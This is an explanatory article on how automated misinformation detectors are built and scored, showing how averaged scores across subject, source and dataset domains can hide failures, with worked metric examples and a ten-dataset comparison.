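# Testing automated misinformation detectors by subject, region and language

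## What misinformation detectors do and how they are scored

An automated misinformation detector is a computer system that labels a piece of text, such as a single claim, a social media post or a whole news article, as true or false, or as supported or refuted by some body of evidence. Researchers build these systems because checking by hand is slow. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a professional fact-checker can spend several hours or days on one claim. The survey defines misinformation as a claim that contradicts or distorts verifiable facts, whether or not anybody meant to deceive. Deliberate deception is called disinformation, but a fact check cannot establish whether the deception was deliberate.

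Papers usually report a single score for a detector on one test set. That score is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of system the detector is, who labelled the test claims, and which scoring formula the paper used.

### Three kinds of detector

One invented claim is that "the health ministry withdrew last winter's flu vaccine after it killed 200 people." In the invented country where this claim circulates, the ministry did withdraw one batch because the boxes carried the wrong expiry date, but nobody died.

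A trained classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled. The simplest version represents a text by its words, gives extra weight to words that are rare in the collection (TF-IDF weighting), and learns how far each word pushes the answer towards "fake" or "real". More recent versions start from a neural network such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and train it further on the labelled examples. Either version will label the vaccine claim "fake" if sentences about vaccines and deaths mostly carried that label in the training data. Because it uses nothing outside the sentence, its output would be the same if the vaccine really had killed 200 people. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that surface patterns alone will not catch well-written misinformation. A classifier can still score well on a test set by using a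 shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on truth, such as the topic or the publisher's house style.

Retrieval-based systems look for evidence first. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, describe the classical design. A retriever picks the K documents in a collection that are most relevant to the claim (they try 5, 10 and 20), and a second model reads the claim with those documents and outputs "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". Some systems first split the claim into parts that can be checked separately. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a language model does this and then runs the rest of the process. The vaccine claim has two parts, that the ministry withdrew the vaccine and that the vaccine killed 200 people.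 If the search finds the ministry's notice about the expiry dates, the verdict is "refuted", but if it finds only the headline "Ministry withdraws flu vaccine", the verdict may well be "supported".

Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for these systems, since in many cases the system does not assess the evidence. "Refuted" then means that the claim conflicts with the documents the search returned. Researchers also run a claim-only test, in which the system receives the claim and no documents, to find out whether the evidence contributes anything. A high claim-only score suggests that the system can predict the labels from the wording of the claims.

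The remaining option is to ask a general-purpose language model. In *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts, the shortest of which was essentially an instruction to classify the text as fake or real, followed by the text. They also tried adding six labelled examples. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a claim and the name of whoever made it, and let them abstain by answering "Not Enough Information".

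Without web search, the model can answer the question about the vaccine only from what it retained from its training text, which may include nothing about an event last winter. With web search, it becomes a retrieval-based system that draws on the live web instead of a fixed collection. DeVerna and colleagues also tested an intermediate option, giving the models summaries from a database of published fact-checks. Many people already use chat assistants as misinformation detectors without thinking of them that way. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that users increasingly ask these assistants whether something they came across online is true.

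### Where the claims and labels come from

Researchers score a system against a benchmark, which is a set of texts with agreed labels. The survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023) counts a collection as a fact-checking dataset only if it includes claims, evidence and verdicts. Many well-known fake-news datasets contain only texts and labels, which is enough for a classifier.

Some benchmark authors write their own claims. For FEVER, a large dataset from 2018, annotators altered sentences from Wikipedia to produce 185,445 statements. Others collect claims that journalists have already checked, often from the American website PolitiFact. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) describes how the site chooses and rates claims. Staff look for statements that are verifiable, significant and likely to spread, and that would make an ordinary person wonder whether they are true. A writer researches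 the claim and proposes a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides it. The scale has six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, and "pants on fire" for falsehoods that are also ridiculous. The vaccine claim would probably be rated "mostly false", which PolitiFact uses for statements that contain an element of truth but leave out critical facts.

In *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) turned these ratings into LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements that researchers still use. To check the labels, Wang reviewed a random sample of PolitiFact's reports and agreed with the verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a fairly weak test, because agreeing with a journalist's argument after reading it is easier than reaching the same verdict alone. PolitiFact also rates whether politicians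 have changed position, on a separate "Flip-O-Meter", and Wang merged those ratings into the truth scale, so that a "full flop" became "false". Some of LIAR's "false" items are therefore changes of position rather than false statements. DeVerna and colleagues, who also used PolitiFact, removed 298 Flip-O-Meter items for this reason.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) used a more thorough process, starting from 8,000 articles by 50 fact-checking organisations. One annotator extracted each claim and added missing context. A second wrote questions about the claim, answered them from the web and gave a verdict. A third, who saw only those questions and answers, gave an independent verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they still differed, the researchers dropped the claim. That left 4,568 claims. When a second set of annotators redid 100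 of them from the evidence search onwards, agreement was a kappa of 0.619, or 0.503 by a stricter formula. Because careful people with web access do not fully agree on these verdicts, it is unclear what a perfect score for a machine would mean.

How claims are selected matters as much as how they are labelled. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62.0 percent of the claims are refuted and 25.5 percent supported, because journalists tend to pick claims that look wrong. The base rate is the share of claims in a body of text that are false, and the base rate among fact-checked claims is a poor estimate of the one on a social media feed.

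Many detectors output only two labels, so researchers have to divide longer rating scales into two groups. For LIAR, they usually count half-true as real, as *An Experimental Comparison*, *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025) and *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) do. This split is close to balanced, with 56 percent true and 44 percent fake in *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019). But half-true is roughly a fifth of the data, and counting it as fake would make the dataset 60 to 65 percent fake. *TELLER* (2024) doesn't list half-true in either group, but the dataset sizes it reports add up to 12,757 statements, nearly all of LIAR, so it must include most of the half-true items. Scores on "binary LIAR" from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

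The choice of labels also affects a system's measured accuracy. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70 percent of claims when there were only two labels. On the six-step scale, its accuracy ranged from 10 percent for "true" claims to 47 percent for "mostly true" ones.

In other datasets, the two labels do not mean true and false. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) sorts Reddit posts about cancer into "misinformation" and "other", and puts unclear cases in "other". In FakeVsSatire, one of the ten datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues use, the "real" class consists of satirical articles, so a detector that labels a made-up satirical story "fake" is scored as wrong.

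### Scores from one table of counts

Suppose a test set holds 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a detector labels 16 claims false.

| | Detector answers "false" | Detector answers "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Claim is true | 4 | 76 | 80 |

All the common metrics come from these four counts. Treating "false" as the label to detect:

- Accuracy is the share of all claims that get the right label: (12 + 76) / 100 = 0.88.
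- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false: 12 / 16 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags: 12 / 20 = 0.60.
- The false positive rate is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags: 4 / 80 = 0.05.
- The false negative rate is the share of false claims that it misses: 8 / 20 = 0.40, always one minus recall.
- F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which gives 0.67 here. It stays low if either of them is low.
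- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. The same sum for the label "true" gives 0.93, so macro-F1 is 0.80.

A detector that answered "true" to everything would have an accuracy of 0.80 on this set but a macro-F1 of 0.44, because its F1 on false claims would be zero. On AVeriTeC's test set, answering "refuted" every time gives an accuracy of 0.62 and a macro-F1 of about 0.19 over the four labels. Usmanova and colleagues warn that the two measures can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when labels are very uneven, so a paper that reports only accuracy on such a test set can hide poor results on the rarer labels.

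Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the detector stays the same. If half the items in the set were false and the two error rates were unchanged, precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.92.

None of these formulas accounts for how much harm an error does. *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, which sorts Reddit comments by whether they spread or correct a false story, argues that missing a comment that spreads the story does more harm than missing one that corrects it. A platform that deletes whatever its detector flags might reasonably worry more about false positives. On a six-step scale, the formulas also don't measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one, so answering "mostly true" for a "true" claim counts as the same mistake as answering "pants on fire".

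Scoring needs a rule for abstentions. If they are counted, every "Not Enough Information" lowers recall for the correct label. Excluding them limits the score to the claims the system answered, which makes a system that skips hard claims look better. DeVerna and colleagues do not include the abstention label as a class in their macro average, because no PolitiFact claim carries it, and they report separately how often each model used it.

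### What "domain" can mean

A domain is a group of claims that share some characteristic, and a slice is the part of a test set that belongs to one domain. Researchers disagree about which characteristic defines a domain. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls "domain" an overloaded term, usually meaning topic or genre but also used for style, medium, language and the writers' demographics. Misinformation research uses the term in at least seven senses.

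| Sense | Example of two domains | Why scores may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Vaccines; election spending | Different vocabulary, evidence in different places |
| Genre | One-sentence statements; full articles | Longer texts carry more cues of style |
| Source | Claims from PolitiFact; claims from a gossip-checking site | Different rules for choosing and rating claims |
| Region | Claims about the United States; claims about Ghana | Less online evidence for some places |
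| Language | English; Bengali | Less training text in some languages |
| Period | Claims from 2016; claims from last month | A model may have met the old answer in training and cannot have met the new one |
| Dataset | LIAR; FakeVsSatire | All of the above, plus what the labels mean |

Testing across time periods is especially difficult with language models. Schlichtkrull and colleagues ordered AVeriTeC by date so that a model trained only on text from before the test period could not have learned the answers. The test claims end in December 2021, so this safeguard does not work for models trained on later text.

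Dell’Oglio and colleagues use the dataset sense, and they state that it bundles topic, genre, platform, time and labelling policy, which their experiments cannot separate. For example, LIAR-PLUS, an extended version of LIAR, holds short political statements from 2007 to 2016, with labels reduced from a six-point scale. Infodemic holds social media posts about Covid-19 from 2020, which were labelled fake or real from the start. If a detector does better on Infodemic, health could be easier than politics, but the cause could equally be the platform, the year or the absence of half-true items. Dataset size can matter too. In *TELLER*, the political half of FakeNewsNet supplies 469 training articles and the entertainment half supplies 6,999, so a gap in performance between them might have little to do with subject.

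Even when "domain" is used in only one sense, people often disagree about which domain a text belongs to. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), people labeled text by characteristics such as genre and topic, and their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.66.

How a claim is checked depends on its subject. Political statements often combine several assertions, some more accurate than others, and the verdict can depend on context. Scientific claims have to be checked against technical papers, which may use very different wording. Health claims share that problem, and they come mixed with personal experiences that nobody can check and questions on which the evidence is unsettled. Entertainment gossip often concerns private matters, so there may be no public document to retrieve.

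## How one average score can hide a failing domain

Most test sets mix domains, and each domain affects the overall score in proportion to how many claims it contributes. If *s* is a domain's share of the test claims and *a* is the detector's accuracy on them, then for *k* domains

overall accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ

Each domain adds exactly its share of the test set times its accuracy to the overall accuracy, because that product is the number of right answers in the domain divided by the size of the whole test set. The example below uses an invented test set of 10,000 claims.

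| Domain | Claims | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7,000 | 92% | 6,440 |
| Entertainment | 2,000 | 88% | 1,760 |
| Health | 700 | 65% | 455 |
| Science | 300 | 55% | 165 |
| All | 10,000 | 88.2% | 8,820 |

A paper that reported only the 88.2 percent average would be correct, but its readers could not tell that the detector gets more than a third of the health claims and nearly half of the science claims wrong. Science claims have so little weight in that average that it would fall only to about 86.6 percent if the detector got all of them wrong, and a 2.4-point improvement on politics would make up the loss.

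Suppose a health ministry runs the same detector on claims that the public sends in, of which 20 percent concern politics, 20 percent entertainment, 40 percent health and 20 percent science. With the same four accuracies, overall accuracy is 0.2 × 92 + 0.2 × 88 + 0.4 × 65 + 0.2 × 55 = 73 percent. A system's deployment mix is the proportion of claims from each domain that it receives in use. Anyone who knows the accuracy per domain can redo this sum for their own deployment mix, but they can't do it from the 88.2 percent average alone. Even 73 percent is probably too high, since the calculation relies on accuracy within each domain staying the same for claims from a new source and a new year.

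### Topic as a shortcut

A detector can also reach a respectable score by recognising topics instead of misinformation, if the share of false claims in the test set differs by topic. Take 100 health claims, 80 of them false, and 100 political claims, 20 of them false. A system that labels every health claim false and every political claim true gets 160 of the 200 right, or 80 percent. This share also differs by topic in real collections, for instance in posts from the Chinese platform Weibo.

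Breaking accuracy down by domain doesn't expose this system, because it scores 80 percent on each half. One way to catch it is to notice that always giving the more common answer would also score 80 percent. Another is to use AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" (some papers write AUROC). Many detectors first produce a number, such as an estimated probability that the claim is false, and then apply a cut-off. AUC ignores the cut-off and measures the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher number than a randomly chosen true one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

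The topic-only system gives every health claim a 1 and every political claim a 0. Pairing each of the 100 false claims with each of the 100 true claims gives 10,000 pairs. In 6,400 pairs the false claim is about health and the true one about politics, so the system ranks them correctly. In 400 pairs the topics are reversed, so it ranks them wrongly. The remaining 3,200 pairs each come from a single domain, so they tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The pooled AUC, computed over all claims, is therefore (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80, but the AUC within each domain is only 0.50 because every pair ties.

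| Metric | Both domains pooled | Health only | Politics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Real datasets can be worse than this. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used corpus of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles. A classifier given only the subject field (labels such as "worldnews") reached an F1 of 1.000, because no subject label occurs in both classes. Verma then deleted that field, duplicate articles and the name of the news agency that supplied all the genuine articles, but a simple classifier still reached 0.981. Verma attributes this to house style. Words like "said" and the names of weekdays are associated with genuine articles, while "video" and "featured image" are associated with fake ones.

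Verma then applied classifiers trained on this corpus to LIAR, the collection of PolitiFact statements, and got AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. LIAR statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so some of the drop may come from length alone. Still, the classifiers had learned very little about truth in general.

*A Machine Learning Analysis of the Features in Deceptive and Credible News* (2019) noted that its classifier did better where fake and real articles covered different topics, and suggested that the classifier might be sorting by topic. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tested topic as a shortcut alongside sentiment, style and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is to a language model.

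### Which metrics split into domain parts

Overall accuracy is the average of the domain accuracies, weighted by each domain's share of the claims, because every claim counts once in the denominator whatever the detector does. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that precision, recall and F1 don't generally average this way, because their denominators vary. Precision divides by the number of claims the detector flagged, so pooled precision weights each domain by its share of the flags, and two detectors tested on the same claims can have different weights. Recall is better for comparing detectors because it weights each domain by its share of the false claims, which is the same for every detector. F1 for the label "false" is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all false claims, so its weights also depend on what the detector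 flags.

AUC fails to split for another reason, which is that many of its pairs consist of two claims from different domains. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write it as

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ AUCᵢⱼ

where AUCᵢⱼ compares the false claims of domain *i* with the true claims of domain *j*, and wᵢⱼ is the share of all pairs that are of this kind. (*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) has an earlier version for groups of people.) For the topic-only system the sum is 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.80. Most of the score comes from telling health from politics.

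Sudjianto and Liu recommend reporting the Brier score or log loss alongside AUC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The Brier score and log loss can both be split by domain in the same way as accuracy, but they require a detector that outputs probabilities.

The clearest measurements of an inflated pooled AUC come from outside misinformation research. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests predictors of whether an AI agent will fail at a task. A predictor that used only task difficulty had a pooled AUC of 0.9454 but an AUC of 0.5 within tasks. The within-task AUC is 0.5 because a score that is constant within a group can only produce ties there, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) explains for a similar setting. The inflation is extreme in the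 agent study because more than 99.93 percent of its pairs compared different combinations of model and task. The effect is milder with two domains, as in the health and politics example, where 68 percent of pairs cross domains.

*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) is closer to a mixed misinformation benchmark, because it pools a few collections of recordings with different rates of depression. Predicting depression only from which collection a recording came from gave an AUC of 0.697. When the researchers subsampled every collection to the same 19 percent rate, this fell to 0.501. Two speech-based detectors had scored 0.113 and 0.206 higher on pooled data than on held-out collections, and equalising the rates brought both gaps to within error of zero. Cutting the sample by as much without equalising the rates barely changed the gaps, so the smaller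 sample didn't explain why they closed.

### When a better system can get a lower score

If detector A is more accurate than detector B in every domain, and both answer every question on the same test, then A also has the higher overall accuracy. The difference between their overall scores is the sum of s × (a − b) over the domains, where s is the domain's share of the questions, which is the same for both detectors, and a and b are their accuracies in that domain. Every term in that sum is positive.

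A detector that is less accurate in every domain can have the higher average accuracy only if the two detectors are tested on different mixes of domains. Suppose A is the detector from the first table, and B is 5 points worse than A in all four domains. If one paper tests B on the original mix and reports 83.2 percent, and another tests A on the health ministry's mix and reports 73 percent, a reader comparing the two papers would choose B.

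Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and the usual real example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 Berkeley accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments shown in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022). Men and women applied to departments in different proportions, so the two overall rates averaged over different mixes of departments.

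Abstentions can produce a reversal even on a shared test set if the score covers only answered claims. Suppose B answers all the political claims with 90 percent accuracy and all the entertainment claims with 86 percent, but only 50 health claims (at 60 percent) and 10 science claims (at 50 percent). B is worse than A in every domain, yet its accuracy on the claims it answered is 88.9 percent, above A's 88.2, because it skipped most of the claims in the hard domains.

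With F1, a reversal can occur even when both detectors are tested on the same claims and neither abstains. The example below compares two detectors on the same 200 claims, 100 from each of two domains, with 20 false claims per domain.

| | Politics | Health | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: claims flagged (correctly) | 20 (17) | 70 (20) | 90 (37) |
| A: F1 on "false" | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| B: claims flagged (correctly) | 20 (16) | 5 (5) | 25 (21) |
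| B: F1 on "false" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Detector A scores higher than detector B in both domains but lower overall. A flags far more health claims than B does, so health, its weakest domain, has more weight in its average.

AUC allows similar reversals, because a detector that ranks well within each domain may rank badly across them. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) searched for cases in which the winner within every group loses when the mix of groups changes. It found some among language-model results, although they were sensitive to labelling and calibration. It also compared four confidence scores for one image classifier on 15 types of image corruption, and found one reversal and three unresolved cases. This suggests that reversals happen but are not the norm, though two sets of results is a small sample.

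### Pooling the claims or averaging the domains

Scoring each domain separately and taking the plain average, so that science counts as much as politics, can also hide a failing domain. For the detector in the first table, this gives 75 percent instead of 88.2, but four domains at 75 percent each would give the same average. The plain average is also noisier, since 300 science claims now carry a quarter of the weight. It is closer to what the ministry would see, but only by luck, because it depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between domains. If a researcher splits politics into five subtopics, each at 92 percent, the average rises to 83.5 percent with no change to the detector.

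Averaging per-domain scores is better justified for AUC, because it drops the cross-domain pairs that raised the topic-only system's score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses the plain average as its main result for this reason.

But cross-domain pairs matter if one cut-off has to work for every domain. Suppose a detector scores false health claims 0.9, true health claims 0.7, false political claims 0.5 and true political claims 0.3. Its AUC is 1 in each domain. With equal numbers of each kind, the pooled AUC is 0.75, and no cut-off gets more than 75 percent of the claims right. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which every fake scores 0.9 and every real item 0.8. The AUC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 would label everything fake.

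Research on deepfake detectors, which label faces in images and videos as real or manipulated, has measured how much this matters. *When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field's habit of computing AUC separately on each dataset overstates how well detectors would handle a mixture of them. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Exploiting Vulnerabilities for Deepfake Detection* (Nguyễn, 2026), gives the detailed results. It tests seven detectors on each of seven datasets, then on all seven combined. The figures below are percentages, and Cross-AUC is the new metric the thesis proposes.

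| Detector | Average of the seven AUCs | Pooled AUC | Cross-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForensicsAdapter | 90.2 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| LAA-Net | 88.3 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| CADDM | 81.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| SBI | 81.3 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| RECCE | 81.1 | 76.9 | 73.3 |
| Xception | 74.7 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| SLADD | 69.5 | 57.2 | 58.4 |

Here the average overstates the detectors' performance, exceeding the pooled score by 1.8 to 12.3 points. The topic-only system had the opposite problem, a pooled AUC that was too high. The ranking also changes, with CADDM, SBI and RECCE third, fourth and fifth by average but in the reverse order when pooled. The cause appears to be the shifting scores described above. LAA-Net's best cut-off was 0.03 on one dataset and 0.96 on another, so anyone using it on mixed videos would have had to know which dataset each video resembled to choose a cut-off.

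Cross-AUC estimates the pooled AUC from per-dataset results. It takes the harmonic mean of the AUCs, subtracts half their standard deviation, and adds a bonus for polarity, the distance between a detector's scores for real and fake items. Polarity is 1 if a detector gives every real item 0 and every fake 1, and near 0 if it can't tell them apart. The bonus is half the difference between polarity's harmonic mean and its standard deviation across datasets. For all seven detectors, Cross-AUC was closer to the pooled AUC than the average AUC was, and its largest error was 3.8 points.

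This is less impressive than it looks, because Nguyễn chose the harmonic mean and the factor of one half to fit these results best. When the thesis adds an eighth dataset, Cross-AUC misses the pooled AUC by 5.9 points for SBI and 5.2 for LAA-Net. For LAA-Net, the plain average is then about a point below the pooled AUC, so averaging doesn't always overstate performance. Anyone with the scores needed to compute polarity can pool them instead. The measured gap between the plain average and the pooled AUC seems more useful than the new formula.

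Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, use the name Cross-AUC for a different measure. They compare real items from one dataset with fakes from another and average over all 20 such pairings of five datasets, which amounts to keeping only the cross-domain terms in Sudjianto and Liu's formula. These averages are close to the ordinary ones (0.774 against 0.775 for Xception), probably because a shift in scores that makes one pairing harder makes the opposite pairing easier. The damage is visible only in the worst pairing. The two best detectors averaged 0.881 and 0.885 but scored 0.665 and 0.747 on their worst pairings.

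Reporting both an equally weighted average and a size-weighted one takes little extra work. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses the average over families of datasets as its main figure, so that small families count as much as large ones, and also gives the video-weighted AUC.

### The case for a single number

One decent reason to report a single score is that it is more precise than the domain scores. The 88.2 percent average comes from 10,000 claims and would probably move by less than a point on a fresh sample, while the 55 percent for science comes from 300 and could move by five or six. Small differences between domains therefore deserve scepticism, but chance cannot explain the gap between 55 and 92 percent. A precise average is also of little use if it describes a mix of claims that nobody will encounter.

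A single score also lets leaderboards compare systems. On a shared test set, this works when one system is better in every domain. Often each system is better in some domains, and then the ranking depends on the mix of domains chosen by whoever assembled the test set. Suppose a detector C scores 90 percent on politics, 86 on entertainment, 75 on health and 70 on science. On the original mix it averages 87.6 percent, slightly behind A's 88.2. On the ministry's mix it averages 79.2 percent, ahead of A's 73. C overtakes A once health and science together make up about 15 percent of the claims, if the ratio of health to science claims stays the same.

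The argument for a single average score that I find hardest to dismiss is that a buyer has to choose one system, and four scores that favor different systems don't settle which one.

Overall accuracy is a reasonable basis for choosing a detector if each domain is weighted by its share of the content the detector will check in use, and if errors do about the same harm in every domain. If a missed falsehood about health does more harm than one about a film star, the buyer can give health more weight. Both calculations require a separate score for each domain.

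A platform also rarely has to use one detector for every claim. It could use detector A for politics and entertainment and send the 1,000 health and science claims, where A does worst, to human fact-checkers. A would then be right on 91.1 percent of the 9,000 claims it still handled. A platform that had seen only the average score of 88.2 percent would not know which claims to send to the fact-checkers.

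## One protocol, ten fake-news datasets

Scores from different fake-news papers are hard to compare because each paper tends to use its own data, labels and training method. Dell’Oglio and colleagues reduced this problem by running 12 detectors on ten English datasets with the same splits and only two labels, real and fake. This section treats each dataset as one domain. The detectors read only the text of each item and could not search for evidence.

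The researchers trained six of the detectors from scratch: three classifiers, including logistic regression, that use TF-IDF word weights, and three neural networks. They also fine-tuned (trained further) BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. MERMAID, designed for cross-domain use, contains several small "expert" networks and a gate that selects which of them handles each text. The other three are openly available language models, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Zephyr-7B, which the researchers prompted with either no examples or six.

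### What the datasets contain

The largest dataset is ISOT, which Verma audited. Its real articles came from Reuters, and 99.2 percent of them contain the agency's name. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes the fake articles as coming from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list ISOT as manually annotated, but in effect each article's label depends on who published it.

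LIAR-PLUS has 12,784 PolitiFact statements, and here too half-true counts as real.

Fakes contains 804 articles about the war in Syria, from 2011 to 2018, labeled by semi-automated fact-checking. Some of the labels may be wrong. Even if they are all correct, a detector that reads only the article cannot check whether a reported airstrike happened.

Horne, a small set of political articles, puts satire in the real class, as FakeVsSatire does.

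### The pooled score and the ten scores behind it

In the mixed-training design, the researchers trained every detector on 2,000 items, 100 fake and 100 real from each dataset. They then tested each detector on all the remaining items in each dataset, and on a pooled set of 400 of these items, 20 fake and 20 real per dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Items tested | Always giving the commoner label | DeBERTa | Qwen3-32B, no examples |
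|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | Reuters articles; articles from flagged sites | 44,071 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Cidii | Articles and posts on Islamic issues | 522 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Infodemic | Posts about Covid-19 | 10,359 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| NDF | Articles and posts on the Notre-Dame fire | 354 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Horne | Political articles, with satire as real | 126 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
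| Politifact | Political articles | 304 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Celebrity | Celebrity gossip | 300 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FakeVsSatire | Fake political articles; satire as real | 286 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| LIAR-PLUS | Short political statements | 12,586 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Fakes | Articles on the Syrian war | 604 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Pooled test | 40 items from each dataset | 400 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

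The paper calls these scores F1, but they behave like accuracy. Llama3-8B detects none of the fake articles in Fakes and still gets 0.54, which is the share of articles that are real. The baseline is therefore the score in the fourth column.

DeBERTa has the best pooled score, 0.73, but that isn't representative of its performance on any of the ten datasets. It scores between 0.83 and 0.98 on seven of them. On LIAR-PLUS it is two points better than a system that always answers "real", and on Fakes it is worse than that system. No detector scores above 0.58 on Fakes in any of the four designs. The researchers read through DeBERTa's mistakes on Fakes and found that it had labelled invented reports of massacres and military operations as real. These reports often had named towns, official-sounding sources and a neutral tone.

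DeBERTa's accuracy of 0.73 on the pooled test is also lower than expected. The test has equal numbers of items from every dataset and label, so DeBERTa's accuracy should be close to the average of its hit rates on real and fake items across the ten datasets, which is about 0.80. Sampling error on 400 items is only about two points. BERT and Llama3-8B also score about seven points below their own averages, so the 400 items were probably harder than the rest, though the paper doesn't comment on this.

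A second version of the experiment shows how much the pooled score depends on the mix of datasets. The researchers trained on 40 percent of every dataset and built the pooled test from 10 percent of each, so large datasets dominated. ISOT made up about 62 percent of the pooled test and Fakes about 1 percent. DeBERTa's pooled score rose to 0.92, while its scores on Fakes and LIAR-PLUS stayed almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.59. Naive Bayes, one of the word-count classifiers, scored 0.85 on this pooled test but 0.33 on Celebrity, where guessing would give 0.50.

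### Moving to an unseen dataset

The other three designs change what the detector learns from. In the same-dataset design it trains and tests on separate parts of one dataset. In the cross-dataset design it trains on one dataset and takes a test on each of the other nine, which gives 90 pairs. In the leave-one-dataset-out design it trains on everything in nine datasets and takes its test on the tenth. These are the median scores:

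| Detector | Same dataset | Cross-dataset | Mixed training | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.545 |
| MERMAID | not tested | not tested | 0.67 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B, no examples | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

DeBERTa was the best detector on familiar data but barely better than guessing on unfamiliar data. In the leave-one-dataset-out tests, it labelled 96 percent of the fake statements in LIAR-PLUS fake, but also 95 percent of the real ones. The same thing happened on Cidii. ISOT supplied well over half of the training items in both cases, so DeBERTa may have learned that real news reads like Reuters copy and then labelled everything else fake.

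Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, found a similar pattern with BERT. Trained on ISOT, it had a macro-F1 of 0.999 on held-out ISOT articles and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet, which is mostly entertainment news. Its accuracy on FakeNewsNet was 0.285, roughly what a system would get by labelling nearly every article fake, since about a quarter of the articles are fake. Kishi and colleagues conclude that ISOT is unsuitable for testing generalisation because all its real articles come from one publisher.

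Such a collapse can come from lost ability, a badly placed cut-off, or both. Verma separated the two within ISOT by training a word-count classifier on some subjects and testing it on others. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but rose to 0.94 after Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original share of fakes, so most of the fall came from the changed base rate. The same correction did much less for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, which reached only 0.69. DistilBERT had scored above 0.999 on familiar subjects, higher than the word-count classifier, so its weakness was not visible in its ordinary test score. The more powerful model seems to have learned the shortcut more thoroughly.

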